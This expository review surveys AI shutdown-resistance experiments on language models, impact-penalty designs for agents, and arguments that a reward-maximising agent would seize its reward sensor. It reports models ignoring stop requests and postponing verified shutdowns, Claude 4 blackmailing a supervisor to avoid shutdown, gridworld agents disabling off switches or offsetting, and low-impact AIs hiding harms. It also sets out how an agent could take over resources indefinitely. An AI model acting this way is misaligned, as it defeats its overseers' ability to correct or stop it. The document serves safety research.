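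This dispute doesn't apply to an agent whose only goal is that its shutdown button not be pressed, because that goal takes no account of harm or people's wishes. The agent would treat a spoken request only as evidence that a press has become more likely, and so as a reason to act quickly.

### Models told to stop in the middle of a task

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026), whose study Thorstad reviews, asked thirteen language models to solve a series of maths problems. The models ran a command to get each new problem. Partway through, they received a message that running the command again would start a script to shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

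How often models resisted shutdown depended heavily on their instructions. When the prompt included an instruction to comply with shutdown requests, GPT-5 stopped resisting and o3 resisted in 2% of runs, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72%. Grok 4's rate fell only to 67% with a further instruction to shut down even if this interrupted the task. The rate fell to 2% when the prompt put shutdown above any other instruction.

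Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind repeated the test with three leading models in 2025. According to Thorstad, resistance disappeared when they strengthened the request and explained that complying meant continuing to ask for the next problem. It also disappeared when they told the models they were being shut down because a more capable system would replace them and they would be wiped. A model with a survival goal should have resisted more after being told this. The result suggests that the original message had not made clear whether the models should stop or finish the problems.

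In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on a much larger scale. They cut off recordings of agents at work, inserted a request to stop, and asked a model to continue. They tested seven models with six kinds of request at ten cutoff points in 50 tasks from each of three sources, for a total of 63,000 tests. The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or check a digital signature that proved the request came from its operator.

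Models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench Verified (software bugs), 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and 1.4% on SWE-chat (recorded sessions with real developers). OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 each failed in at most 0.3% of tests on all three. The SWE-chat figure slightly overstates resistance, because in nearly a fifth of those failures the model agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone.

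Most models complied much less often in an earlier round of tests, when they could not check who had sent the request. Biyani and colleagues also hid fake shutdown requests in files that the agents read while working. The right response to these requests is to carry on with the task. The table shows the results for Terminal-Bench 2.

| Model | Failed to stop, signature check available | Failed to stop, no check | Stopped for a fake request |
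|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |

Qwen and Fable 5 ignored many genuine requests to stop when they couldn't verify them, but they also ignored nearly all the fake ones. Gemini stopped for almost anyone who asked. So a high rate of non-compliance in the middle column may reflect caution about impostors as much as reluctance to stop. Caution can't be the whole explanation, though, because in 77% of the failures without a signature check across the two benchmarks, the agent kept working and neither refused nor asked to postpone.

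Some models also carried on after confirming that a request was genuine. On SWE-chat, 61% of the failures came after a successful check. The stated reasons were often about the work. In one case, Kimi K3 verified a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because it had not yet submitted a finished fix. When told that it had used 95% of its token budget and must stop, the same model wrote that it had to apply its fix quickly before the budget ran out.

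### Finishing the work and avoiding the press

These experiments fit the agent with an unfinished task, in the left-hand column of the earlier table, better than the agent in the right-hand column. In all three settings of *ShutdownMod*, non-compliance was lowest when the message said that the task had been cancelled. Cancelling the task removes the reason to finish it, but would give no more reason to comply to an agent that wanted to avoid shutdown for its own sake. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), which tests whether a small model chooses to keep running or to stop, also cautions that choosing to keep running doesn't demonstrate a self-preservation motive.

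The experiments are also poorly suited to finding an agent that wants its button not to be pressed. Once a shutdown request has arrived, such an agent has already failed and has nothing to gain by disobeying, so it could stop promptly every time and get a perfect score. Biyani and colleagues recognise that an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking for a shutdown would count as fully compliant in their tests. They add that they tested only goals given in the prompt, so the results provide little evidence about goals that a model might have acquired in training.

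Thorstad describes a well-known test in which a model had the chance to prevent a shutdown. Anthropic's Claude 4 read fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 pm and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. It was trying to control an observer before the event, which is when an agent with a no-press goal would act. But an agent that only wanted to finish its work would have had the same incentive.

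Researchers could separate the two motives by letting the agent finish its work first. If it still spends effort on disabling the button, unfinished work can't be the reason. They could also offer the agent a way to switch off without the button. An agent that wants to keep working would decline, while one that only wants to avoid a press would have a reason to accept.

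## An agent penalised for changing the world

A robot carrying a box across a room can do damage in more ways than its designer could list, such as breaking a vase or blocking a fire exit. Instead of writing a rule against each, the designer can make change itself the event to avoid. An impact penalty lowers the agent's score in proportion to how far it moves the world from a baseline, the state used for comparison. The underlying harm is unwanted damage, and the signal is the measured difference from the baseline. The observer is usually the agent itself, because it calculates the penalty from its own model of the world.

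### A world in which nobody switched the AI on

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, proposed giving an AI the score

U = u − μR

where u measures success at the task, R measures the AI's impact, and μ sets how much impact counts. They want u to have an upper limit that the AI can nearly reach without much difficulty, while R has none. Otherwise the AI might accept an enormous impact in exchange for an enormous gain, such as turning the Earth over to paperclip production.

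The baseline is a world in which the AI never starts. To give that world a definite probability, Armstrong and Levinstein imagine sending the start signal through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. They would also seal the AI in a box so that nobody can see whether it is running. The box is meant to keep people's reactions to the AI's existence from counting as impact.

Every action rearranges atoms, so R has to ignore most differences. One proposal describes the world by millions or billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Each combination of values is a cell, and the penalty is

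R = max |P(cell | AI on) − P(cell | AI off)|

where the maximum runs over all cells. Nobody has to measure the variables precisely, because the AI only estimates how likely each combination is.

Using probabilities also excuses the AI from consequences that it could not foresee. Suppose it serves apricots for breakfast to a capricious voter, who decides an election by voting for Alice instead of Bob because of them. The breakfast changed the winner, but beforehand it made neither candidate more likely to win, so the penalty R stays low.

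The formula can miss large changes, though. Suppose the future is equally likely to fall into any of a million cells without the AI, and into any of a different million with it. The AI has changed every possible outcome, but no cell's probability has moved by more than one in a million. This version of R is high only if the AI makes a few cells much more or less likely. Adding up the differences over all cells would avoid the problem, and Armstrong and Levinstein mention that softer versions of the formula might work.

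Armstrong and Levinstein also warn, in a footnote, that an extremely powerful AI could take control of the world and set the variables to any values it wanted. The variables are therefore meant to catch an AI before it begins sweeping changes. Each extra variable should make a takeover harder, because the AI has to keep all of them in place at once. But they suggest defining the stock exchange's numbers as the output of one particular wire. An AI that controlled the wire could carry out signal suppression on a very large scale, sending plausible prices long after the exchange had closed.

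### Harmless or hidden

Another definition in the same paper equates low impact with being undetectable. If no record remains of a nineteenth-century Londoner, that person probably had little effect on the present. The AI imagines an ideal reasoner who examines the world perhaps 50 years later. It estimates what fraction of all the data this reasoner would need before the evidence became ten times as likely with the AI as without it, or the reverse. An AI that had transformed the world would leave traces everywhere, so a small sample would be enough.

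The published formula sets R equal to this fraction, which would give the largest penalty to the AI that is hardest to detect. The penalty should fall as the fraction rises, so a designer would need something like 1 minus the fraction.

An AI with this goal can't succeed just by hiding from people. Deleting a log file might fool the staff, but not a reasoner with access to all the physical evidence, and destroying evidence usually leaves traces too. An AI that had seized factories or governments could hardly erase every sign of having done so within 50 years. If the AI estimates well how detectable it is, the goal rules out most large and lasting changes.

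The goal doesn't rule out harm to individuals. The forgotten Londoner may have been a murderer whose victims left no record either. The goal also discourages honesty about accidents. Suppose the AI spills a toxic chemical into a river. Cleaning it up would remove both the harm and the trace, but the AI has little reason to do so if the river will eventually dilute the chemical beyond detection. Reporting the spill could be worse for its score than saying nothing, because people's response would leave further evidence that the AI had run. Such an AI would probably do no large-scale harm, but it might do smaller harms that stay hidden.

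Even the large-scale protection depends on the AI's own predictions. Armstrong and Levinstein worry that an AI might change what R measures if it modified its prediction software. They also note that several low-impact AIs could together have a large impact, though they suggest a fix for this second problem.

The demand for low impact also makes the AI hard to use. News of its actions might affect economic policy or later AI research, so any useful act could count as a large impact. A designer could put a chatbot in the box to send a message if the AI fails to start, so that a message alone would not prove the AI had started, but the AI would then score best by imitating the chatbot perfectly.

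Armstrong and Levinstein avoid this by comparing only futures in which a particular success occurs. Suppose the AI picks one of a thousand stocks, and a random device picks one if the AI is off. The owners make an announcement if their stock outperforms all the others. R then compares futures with the AI on to futures with it off, counting only those in which the owners make the announcement. The AI can make a one-in-a-thousand success likely, but it has to leave the rest of the world much as it would have been if the random device had picked the winning stock.

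### A conveyor belt with sushi

In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) tested impact penalties in gridworlds. At each step, the agent receives its task reward minus β × d, where d is the actual state's distance from the baseline and β sets the strength of the penalty.

One gridworld is a restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person, who eats it at the end of the belt. The agent gets a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square, and it can get there in the same number of steps whether it leaves the dish alone or knocks it off the belt. Knocking the dish off is interference, which means stopping other people or natural processes from changing the world when the task doesn't require it.

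The distance d depends on which states the agent could still reach. In a world without chance, the reachability of one state from another is γᴺ, where N is the number of steps on the quickest route and γ is a discount factor. Reachability is 1 if the agent is already there and 0 if there is no route. The "unreachability" measure is 1 minus the reachability of the baseline from the actual state. It is at its maximum of 1 after any irreversible change, so the penalty is the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred.

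Relative reachability takes account of how much the agent has lost:

d(s, b) = average over all states z of max(reach(b, z) − reach(s, z), 0)

Here s is the actual state, b is the baseline, and reach(b, z) is the reachability of z from b. Suppose a room contains 100 vases, nothing else in it can change, and γ is 1. With every vase intact, the agent can reach any combination of broken and intact vases. Breaking one vase puts half of those combinations out of reach, so d is 0.5. Breaking a second raises d to 0.75, and breaking all 100 brings it almost to 1. Each broken vase increases d, but the first increases it about as much as the other 99 together.

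### Three baselines

The simplest baseline is the starting state. In the restaurant, the sushi starts out intact. Once the person eats it, the agent can no longer reach a state where the sushi is intact, so the penalty rises even though the agent did nothing. The agent can lower its penalty by taking the dish off the belt, which keeps such states within reach.

The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The person eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to prevent it. But the baseline causes a different problem in a variant of the restaurant with a vase on the belt. The vase breaks if it reaches the end, and the agent gets a reward of 50 for taking it off. The vase is broken in the inaction baseline, so the intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. Once the agent has collected its reward, it can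 reduce the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt to break. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting.

The stepwise inaction baseline compares the agent's latest action only with doing nothing at that step. The agent is penalised once for the rescue, and the intact vase then becomes part of the baseline. Alone, this baseline misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt and it breaks two steps later, by then the vase would break even if the agent did nothing, so the breakage goes unpenalised. The penalty therefore has to compare forecasts, called inaction rollouts, of what follows each choice if the agent does nothing more.

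They tried every combination of baseline and measure. One of the measures was attainable utility, from Turner and colleagues, which is based on how much reward the agent could still earn on other goals. They also compared counting only losses with counting all changes. In a third gridworld, the agent could push a box aside or take a shorter route that pushed the box into a corner, where it could not be retrieved.

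| Task and measure | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi, unreachability | Leaves the dish | Leaves the dish | Leaves the dish |
| Sushi, relative reachability or attainable utility | Takes the dish | Leaves the dish | Leaves the dish |
| Vase, discounted unreachability or relative reachability | Saves the vase | Puts it back | Saves the vase |
| Vase, undiscounted unreachability, or undiscounted relative reachability counting only losses | Saves the vase | Saves the vase | Saves the vase |
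| Vase, relative reachability or attainable utility counting all changes | Saves the vase | Puts it back | Saves the vase |
| Box, unreachability | Corner | Corner | Corner |
| Box, relative reachability or attainable utility | Safe place | Safe place | Safe place |

The attainable utility penalty gave mixed results with the vase under the inaction baseline when it counted only losses, probably because learning had not settled. An agent with an intact vase needs several steps to reach a state with a broken one, and with discounting, that small delay counts as a loss of reachability. Since the agent has no other reward left to earn, even a tiny penalty is enough to make it put the vase back.

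The unreachability measure avoided interference in the restaurant only because its penalty had no influence on the agent's choices. The agent could not return to the starting state whatever it did, so the penalty stayed at its maximum. The same insensitivity explains the failure with the box.

An agent with no penalty did well in both belt tasks, scoring 0.8 with the sushi and 0.98 with the vase, where 1 is the best possible performance. The interference and offsetting therefore came from the penalties. The researchers tried eight values of β and reported the one that gave the best performance by the designer's true standard. The failures are convincing because none of these values prevented them. However, a designer who couldn't use that standard to choose β might do worse than the successes suggest.

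### The ability to pursue other goals

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced attainable utility preservation. The designer gives the agent a set of extra goals, which it doesn't have to pursue, and penalises it for changing how well it could pursue them:

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Here Qᵢ(s, a) is the highest discounted reward the agent could expect on extra goal i after taking action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing. The agent divides this sum by the total reward it could expect on the extra goals after doing nothing, multiplies the result by a weight λ, and subtracts the product from its task reward.

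The extra goals can be random. Breaking a vase makes every goal that involves the vase harder, whether or not the designer thought of the vase. Turner and colleagues found that as few as five random goals could prevent side effects, which suggests that many unrelated goals depend on the same things. With λ above 1, however, the agent never finished its task in the gridworlds where finishing ended the episode, because it would then have been unable to pursue any other goal.

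The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses so that it covers disabling the off switch. If doing nothing leads to shutdown, an agent that disables the switch becomes better able to pursue almost every goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not count that gain.

Turner and colleagues built a gridworld in which a switch shuts the agent down after two steps unless the agent disables it. The agent can reach its goal only by disabling the switch. Krakovna and colleagues tested their own penalties in the same gridworld. The table shows both sets of results.

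| Experiment | Measure | Baseline | Does the agent disable the switch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Unreachability | Inaction | No |
| 2018 | Relative reachability or attainable utility, losses only | Inaction | Yes |
| 2018 | Relative reachability or attainable utility, all changes | Inaction | No |
| 2018 | All measures | Starting state | No |
| 2019 | Attainable utility, losses only | Stepwise inaction | Yes |
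| 2019 | Attainable utility, all changes | Stepwise inaction | No |
| 2019 | Attainable utility, all changes | Inaction | No |
| 2019 | Attainable utility, all changes | Starting state | Yes, unless λ is above 1 |

The two experiments gave different results for the starting-state baseline, probably because Krakovna and colleagues tuned the strength of each penalty for the best result, whereas Turner and colleagues used a default λ of 0.67. With a higher λ, their agent left the switch alone too.

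The penalty also depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose its only extra goal is to stay on, worth 1 per step with a discount factor of 0.996. Disabling the switch now is worth 250, and waiting one step before disabling it is worth 249. The penalty is therefore only 1 if the agent compares just the next action, but 250 if it compares permanent operation with shutdown. A version of Turner and colleagues' agent that made the one-step comparison disabled the switch, while the successful version compared forecasts nine steps long.

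The successful agent left the switch alone because it would be shut down if it did nothing, so preventing the shutdown counted as a change. If shutting down required its cooperation, such as saving files and cutting its own power, the default would be to keep running, and the agent would be penalised for shutting down. An agent with enough to gain from its task could also disable the switch despite the penalty.

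*Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) describes another weakness, which Armstrong had identified. The penalty covers only the agent's own abilities, so the agent can build a helper that it does not control, or persuade a person to act on its behalf. The helper can gain power without adding much to the agent's penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein's approach doesn't have this gap, because its billions of variables describe the world regardless of who changes it.

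### A formal test for interference

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, replaced the penalty with a bonus for remaining able to do whatever task comes next. They model the next task as reaching a randomly chosen state. To define interference, they set the reward for the current task to zero, so only the bonus remains. Let W(π) be the expected discounted bonus from following policy π, and let π₀ be the baseline policy, such as doing nothing. The bonus creates an interference incentive if, for some policy π,

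W(π) > W(π₀)

An agent with nothing to do would then have a reason to depart from the default.

The paper's two-state example, applied to the sushi, shows how easily this can happen. The person eats the dish by default, but the agent can prevent this. Eating is irreversible, so preventing it keeps both states reachable. Suppose the next task requires an uneaten dish with probability p and an eaten one with probability q. The agent has an interference incentive whenever p > (1 − γ)q. If γ is 0.99, the agent has a reason to keep the dish from the person unless the next task is at least 100 times as likely to require an eaten dish as an uneaten one.

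The remedy is an imaginary reference agent that follows the baseline policy during the current task. When the next task begins, both agents try to reach its goal, and the real agent gets the bonus only once both have succeeded. If the real agent needs n steps and the reference agent needs n₀, the bonus is γ raised to the larger of n and n₀. The reference agent has let the person eat the sushi, so it can never reach a goal that requires the sushi to be intact, and the real agent gains nothing by saving it.

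The larger of n and n₀ can't be less than n₀, so no policy earns a bigger bonus on any future task than γ to the power n₀, which the baseline policy already earns. This proof covers only environments without chance. If a visitor knocks over a vase one time in ten, a fair comparison requires the visitor to behave the same way for the real agent and the reference agent. Krakovna and colleagues say it is unclear how to arrange this outside a simulation.

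In the sushi restaurant, the agent without a reference interfered in every episode, and the agent with one never did. When a neural network estimated the bonus, the agent without a reference interfered 0.64 times per episode, compared with 0.05 for the agent with one. Calculating the bonus exactly took too much memory on a puzzle with three boxes and three coins. The network could handle that puzzle, but the agent trained with its estimates still caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent with no bonus.

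This method compares the agent with inaction from the start, which brings back the incentive to offset. Krakovna and colleagues accept this because some offsetting is useful. Suppose an agent has to open the front door to go shopping, and wind will blow over a vase if the door stays open. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalised for the broken vase when it opens the door and gains nothing by closing it. Comparing the agent with inaction from the start lets it avoid the penalty by closing the door.

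One proposal for stopping the agent from undoing its task is to reward every state in which the task is complete, such as every step at which a rescued vase is intact. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, object that many tasks have no clear point of completion, and that a large enough reward could make the agent ignore later side effects. An agent that keeps earning reward as long as the vase is intact would also have a reason to resist shutdown.

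### When doing nothing is dangerous or optimal

Using inaction as the standard assumes that inaction is safe. Lindner and colleagues point out that a car on a motorway will probably crash if its driver does nothing. Krakovna and colleagues had already noticed in 2018 that if the default at every moment is a crash, spilling coffee in the car adds nothing to the penalty. Following the road would be a better default, but then the designer has to specify a safe policy for each task.

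Assuming inaction in forecasts causes problems even when standing still is safe. An agent considering a jump, for example, would have to evaluate it as if it could do nothing to prepare for landing.

Chaotic environments create a different problem, because a small movement can eventually change the weather, so the world after almost any action differs greatly from the world after none. A strong penalty then stops the agent from acting at all. A weaker one lets it act, but may penalise a hurricane no more than a harmless change in the weather. The problem gets worse with more capable agents, because they foresee more of the consequences. Lindner and colleagues recommend returning to Armstrong and Levinstein's comparison of probabilities, which averages over disturbances that the agent didn't cause.

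The designer also has to decide which changes matter. Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant whose controller is penalised according to the mass of waste produced. The controller may choose a reaction that produces a small amount of poison over one that produces a larger mass of oxygen. Naiff and Goel cite a more extreme example from Armstrong, in which an AI slightly disturbs the Earth's balance and shifts the orbits of the planets over a billion years. Measured by displaced mass, killing everyone would be a far smaller change.

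Even with a good measure of impact, there may be no penalty strength that produces useful and careful work. Suppose an agent can do nothing, work carefully or work recklessly. The last three columns show the task score minus λ times the impact, where λ is the penalty strength.

| Choice | Task score | Impact | Total, λ = 5 | Total, λ = 3 | Total, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
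| Work carefully | 6 | 2 | −4 | 0 | 4 |
| Work recklessly | 10 | 3 | −5 | 1 | 7 |

When the designer lowers λ to about 3.3, the agent switches from doing nothing to working recklessly. Careful work is not the best choice at any λ. A rule that no run may have an impact above 2 would make careful work the best choice, but the designer would have to know where to set the limit. Armstrong and Levinstein warn of a similar jump. They imagine a designer who lowers μ a million times without effect, then lowers it once more and sends the AI straight to dangerous behaviour.

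### Recent work

According to *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025), impact measures remain limited to simple settings such as gridworlds, partly because they require the agent to observe the state of its environment. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, adapts attainable utility preservation to an agent that sees only part of the world. The adapted measure compares what the agent expects, given its beliefs, before and after acting. Low impact ranks fourth among this agent's five goals, after deferring to people, keeping the off switch working and telling the truth, and ahead of the task. Protection of the switch therefore doesn't depend on the impact penalty alone.

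If an agent's penalty depends on its beliefs, the agent might lower the penalty by corrupting those beliefs. Naiff and Goel consider this incentive stronger than the one for ordinary reward tampering, because the corrupted beliefs would also let the agent pursue its task without restraint. Having the agent plan with its current model would remove the incentive, as it does for the cleaning robot with a belief-based reward.

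*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) extends the method to language-model agents. It replaces the extra goals with scores from several overseers, and it raises λ after each observed bad outcome and lowers it after each safe one. Designers therefore don't have to guess λ in advance, but an agent that could hide bad outcomes would also weaken the restraint on itself.

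People can also manipulate the choice of baseline. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes charging for an agent's side effects relative to a default action, and fixing that default by contract. Otherwise the operator could wait to see the charge and then choose the default that made it smallest.

Language-model agents cause side effects. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports unauthorised actions, such as contacting the wrong person, in 15.2% of runs by eleven models on email, calendar and ticket tasks. The rate was 38.8% on ambiguous requests and averaged 8.4% on the rest. An impact penalty might make an agent stop instead of guessing, but it can't reveal which appointment the user meant. On the coding tasks in *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), agents completed over 95% of the work but did so without unintended harm only 37.0%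 of the time. Those tasks were chosen for the benchmark, so the figure doesn't estimate how often coding agents do harm in everyday use.

Penalising harm directly reduces it, but also makes agents help less often. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), agents could do favours for one team that might damage the work of an absent team. A penalty for such damage cut the rate of harm among risky favours from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the share of all favours granted also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%. Automatic feedback about downstream errors appeared to help agents find safer ways to grant favours without refusing them.

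A penalty of this kind also requires somebody to recognise the harm. *AgentHorizon* (2026) asked ten AI judges to classify the mistakes of agents that operate computers. The best judge correctly labelled 77.7% of critical mistakes but only 24.1% of bad side effects, and two judges labelled none of the side effects correctly. These figures may understate how many side effects the judges detected, because judges received no credit for those they detected but labelled as another type of mistake.

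## An agent that guards a favourable reading for ever

Designers use impact penalties partly because an agent may gather far more resources than its task seems to need. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) make the most extreme prediction of this kind in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. They argue that a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learner would probably take control of the sensor that supplies its reward, then keep spending energy to protect it, because more protection would always improve its score.

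The thought experiment starts with a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera films the box, a program reads the number from the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward. The box is always right, unlike the cleaning robot's sensor, which can't recognise a clean floor.

The agent's past rewards fit two theories, that its reward depends on the number on the box or that it depends on the number the camera sees. In an article for The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter describe how the agent could test them by putting a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward then matches the number on the paper, which refutes the theory about the box. From then on, the agent tries to keep the camera's reading at 1. In this example, the signal is a drop in the reading, the underlying harm is a worse world, and the observer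 is the camera.

*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) recounts an earlier argument by Ring and Orseau about an agent with a "delusion box" that lets it rewrite its own observations. A reward-maximising agent chooses to use the box because doing so gives it a constant reward of 1 instead of a lower average. Cohen and colleagues ask what the agent does next, since somebody might take the paper away or a comet might hit the camera. In the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, Cohen says the agent can always use more energy to build a more secure fortress around its sensors. He and his colleagues conclude that the agent would eventually leave people without the energy to grow food.

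### Which assumptions carry the conclusion

Cohen sets out six assumptions in an interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

| Assumption | Where it could fail |
|---|---|
| The agent forms theories about the source of its reward at least as well as people do | A narrow system that can do its task without such theories |
| It plans rationally under uncertainty and values information | An agent whose designer deliberately prevents this, as Cohen has done in one design |
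| It doesn't start out strongly favouring the box over the camera | A chess program, for which "winning brings reward" is far simpler than a theory about computers on Earth |
| Testing the theories costs little | An agent that cares only about its next few rewards |
| Some course of action would give it secure control of its reward | An agent with very few possible actions |
| It beats less capable opponents whenever winning is possible | An agent not much more capable than people |

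The assumptions about theories, planning, initial beliefs and testing explain why the agent comes to care about the camera. They are unnecessary when the goal is the absence of an event. An owner who writes "the alarm must not sound" has already made the signal the goal, so the agent doesn't have to discover it. The assumptions about control and winning explain how local tampering becomes a disaster for everyone else.

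None of the six implies that the agent will guard the camera for ever. Whether it does depends on its score, which counts rewards over a very long time and doesn't penalise energy use. Cohen gives the example of an agent that can raise its probability of maximal reward over the next million years from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷. When an interviewer suggested that a comet defence might cost too much, Cohen replied that it is unclear how to build such a cost into an agent.

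The designer could press a button whenever paper covers the camera, to try to teach the agent that readings from the paper don't count. But the agent could adopt the theory that its reward is whatever the camera sees while nobody presses the button. Cohen thinks many such complications might eventually make the theory about the camera less plausible than the theory about the box, but he knows of no worked-out method.

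Some researchers object that reward selects agents during training, but the trained agent need not want it. The interviewer compares this to breeding from the best dog in a litter, which doesn't make its puppies want to win the breeder's contest. Cohen replies that an agent facing one new video game after another must treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence of what it should do, and can then interfere with that observation. This reply is good for agents that must learn new goals as they go, but weaker for agents that can rely on habits. The o3 checkpoint that adjusted its behaviour to its grader's preferences shows that training can produce some sensitivity to the score, but it doesn't show a plan to guard the score.

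### Bounded goals and extra certainty

Capping the score doesn't remove the incentive to keep going. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this point in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, using the example of an AI much like the one that keeps re-counting its thousand paperclips.

*Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (Soares, 2017) illustrates the same point with the enchanted broom in Disney's *Fantasia*, which has to fill a cauldron. The goal is modest, but maximising the probability of reaching it is an open-ended task. If the broom is 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full, it will use any spare resources to become a little surer, even though it gains nothing from a second cauldron or from extra water as such. It may fetch more water in case the cauldron leaks, or in case "full" means slightly above the brim.

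The broom is mainly uncertain whether it has finished. An agent that guards a favourable reading also faces a new risk in every future period, so its task would be open-ended even if it could observe the present perfectly.

### The chance that the event never happens

Let h(t) be the hazard rate in period t, with every h(t) below 1. The probability of getting through T periods without the event is

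(1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(T))

The probability that the event never happens is the limit of this product as T grows. It is positive only if the hazards have a finite sum. For any hazard h, 1 − h is at most e⁻ʰ, so the product is at most e raised to minus the sum of the hazards. If that sum is infinite, the product is zero. If the sum is finite, the hazards must eventually fall below one half, where 1 − h is at least e⁻²ʰ. The later terms then have a positive product, and the earlier ones can't make the whole product zero because there are finitely many of them and each is positive.

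| Hazard in period t | Sum of all hazards | Chance that the event never happens |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.01 | Infinite | 0 |
| 0.01/t | Infinite | 0 |
| 0.01/t² | 0.016 | 0.984 |
| Starts at 0.01 and halves every period | 0.02 | 0.980 |

If the chance of the event in each period stays constant, however small, the event is certain to happen in the long run. An agent that must prevent it for ever therefore has to keep improving its protection, and fast enough. If the chance of the event in period t is 0.01/t, for example, the chance that it has not yet happened is still about 0.87 after a million periods, but approaches zero as time goes on.

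Now suppose the agent has to prevent the event for only 100 periods. The hazard is 0.01 per period, and each unit of resources halves it in every period.

| Units | Hazard per period | Chance of no event in 100 periods | Gain from the last unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.366 | – |
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.606 | 0.240 |
| 5 | 0.00031 | 0.969 | 0.030 |
| 9 | 0.000020 | 0.998 | 0.0020 |
| 10 | 0.0000098 | 0.999 | 0.00098 |
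| 20 | 0.0000000095 | 0.999999 | 0.00000095 |

An agent with a pure event-absence goal never stops buying, because every unit raises the probability by some amount and nothing else counts.

### Prices, horizons and thresholds

If the absence of the event is worth 1 and each unit subtracts 0.001, the agent stops at 9 units, because the tenth would add only 0.00098. If the absence is worth 1,000, the agent stops at 19. For a hazard of 0.01 over T periods, the best number of units is about log₂(0.01 × T × V/c), rounded down, where V is the value of avoiding the event and c is the amount each unit subtracts.

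Only the ratio of value to price matters, so making resources a thousand times cheaper has the same effect as making the event a thousand times more important. A price that restrains an agent today may stop restraining it once it finds cheaper ways to get resources.

The small increase from 9 to 19 units also depends on how quickly extra units lower the hazard. If n units instead lower it to 0.01/(1 + n), the agent buys 30 units at the original stakes and about 1,000 when the event matters a thousand times more. With a price on resources, the agent still stops buying at some point, but it may have taken a great deal by then.

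Shortening the horizon helps less than one might expect. With the original halving rule, value and price, the agent buys 16 units when the horizon is 10,000 periods, 9 units when it is 100 and 5 units when it is 5. Very short horizons can also remove the incentive to tamper in the first place, as they did for the agents in *MONA*.

When the horizon is endless and each unit of protection has a fixed price, any finite purchase leaves a constant hazard, so the event is still certain to happen eventually. An agent that scores only if the event never happens, and must pay for each unit, therefore does best to buy nothing.

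Discounting also makes protection less valuable. Suppose an agent earns 1 for each period until the event, starting with the present one, and faces a constant hazard of 0.01 per period. Without protection, it can expect 92% of the maximum discounted total if its discount factor is 0.9, 50% if it is 0.99 and 9% if it is 0.999. Perfect protection would therefore add 8% of the maximum in the first case and 91% in the last.

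An agent that discounts the future fairly strongly may still have an incentive to resist people. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) considers an agent with unintended goals and a 1% chance of shutdown at each step. If confronting its operators carries no penalty, the agent gains from doing so at any discount factor above about 0.91. An agent with a discount factor near that threshold gives little weight to anything more than a few dozen steps away. A penalty for confrontation raises the threshold.

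A satisficing agent accepts any plan that is good enough. If its threshold is a 0.99 chance of getting through 100 periods, 7 units are enough. Like a robot with room to spare under its collision limit, it gains nothing from going further. But the threshold alone doesn't rule out a plan to collect a million units. If the threshold is a 0.99 chance that the event will never happen, the agent still needs protection that improves for ever, because the hazards over all periods must total no more than about 0.01.

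### When gathering resources is itself a risk

Seizing resources may provoke the event the agent wants to prevent. Suppose an attempt to seize complete protection succeeds with probability q and otherwise triggers the event at once. Over 100 periods, an agent with no protection gains from the attempt if q is above 0.366. With 10 units of protection, it gains only if q is above 0.999.

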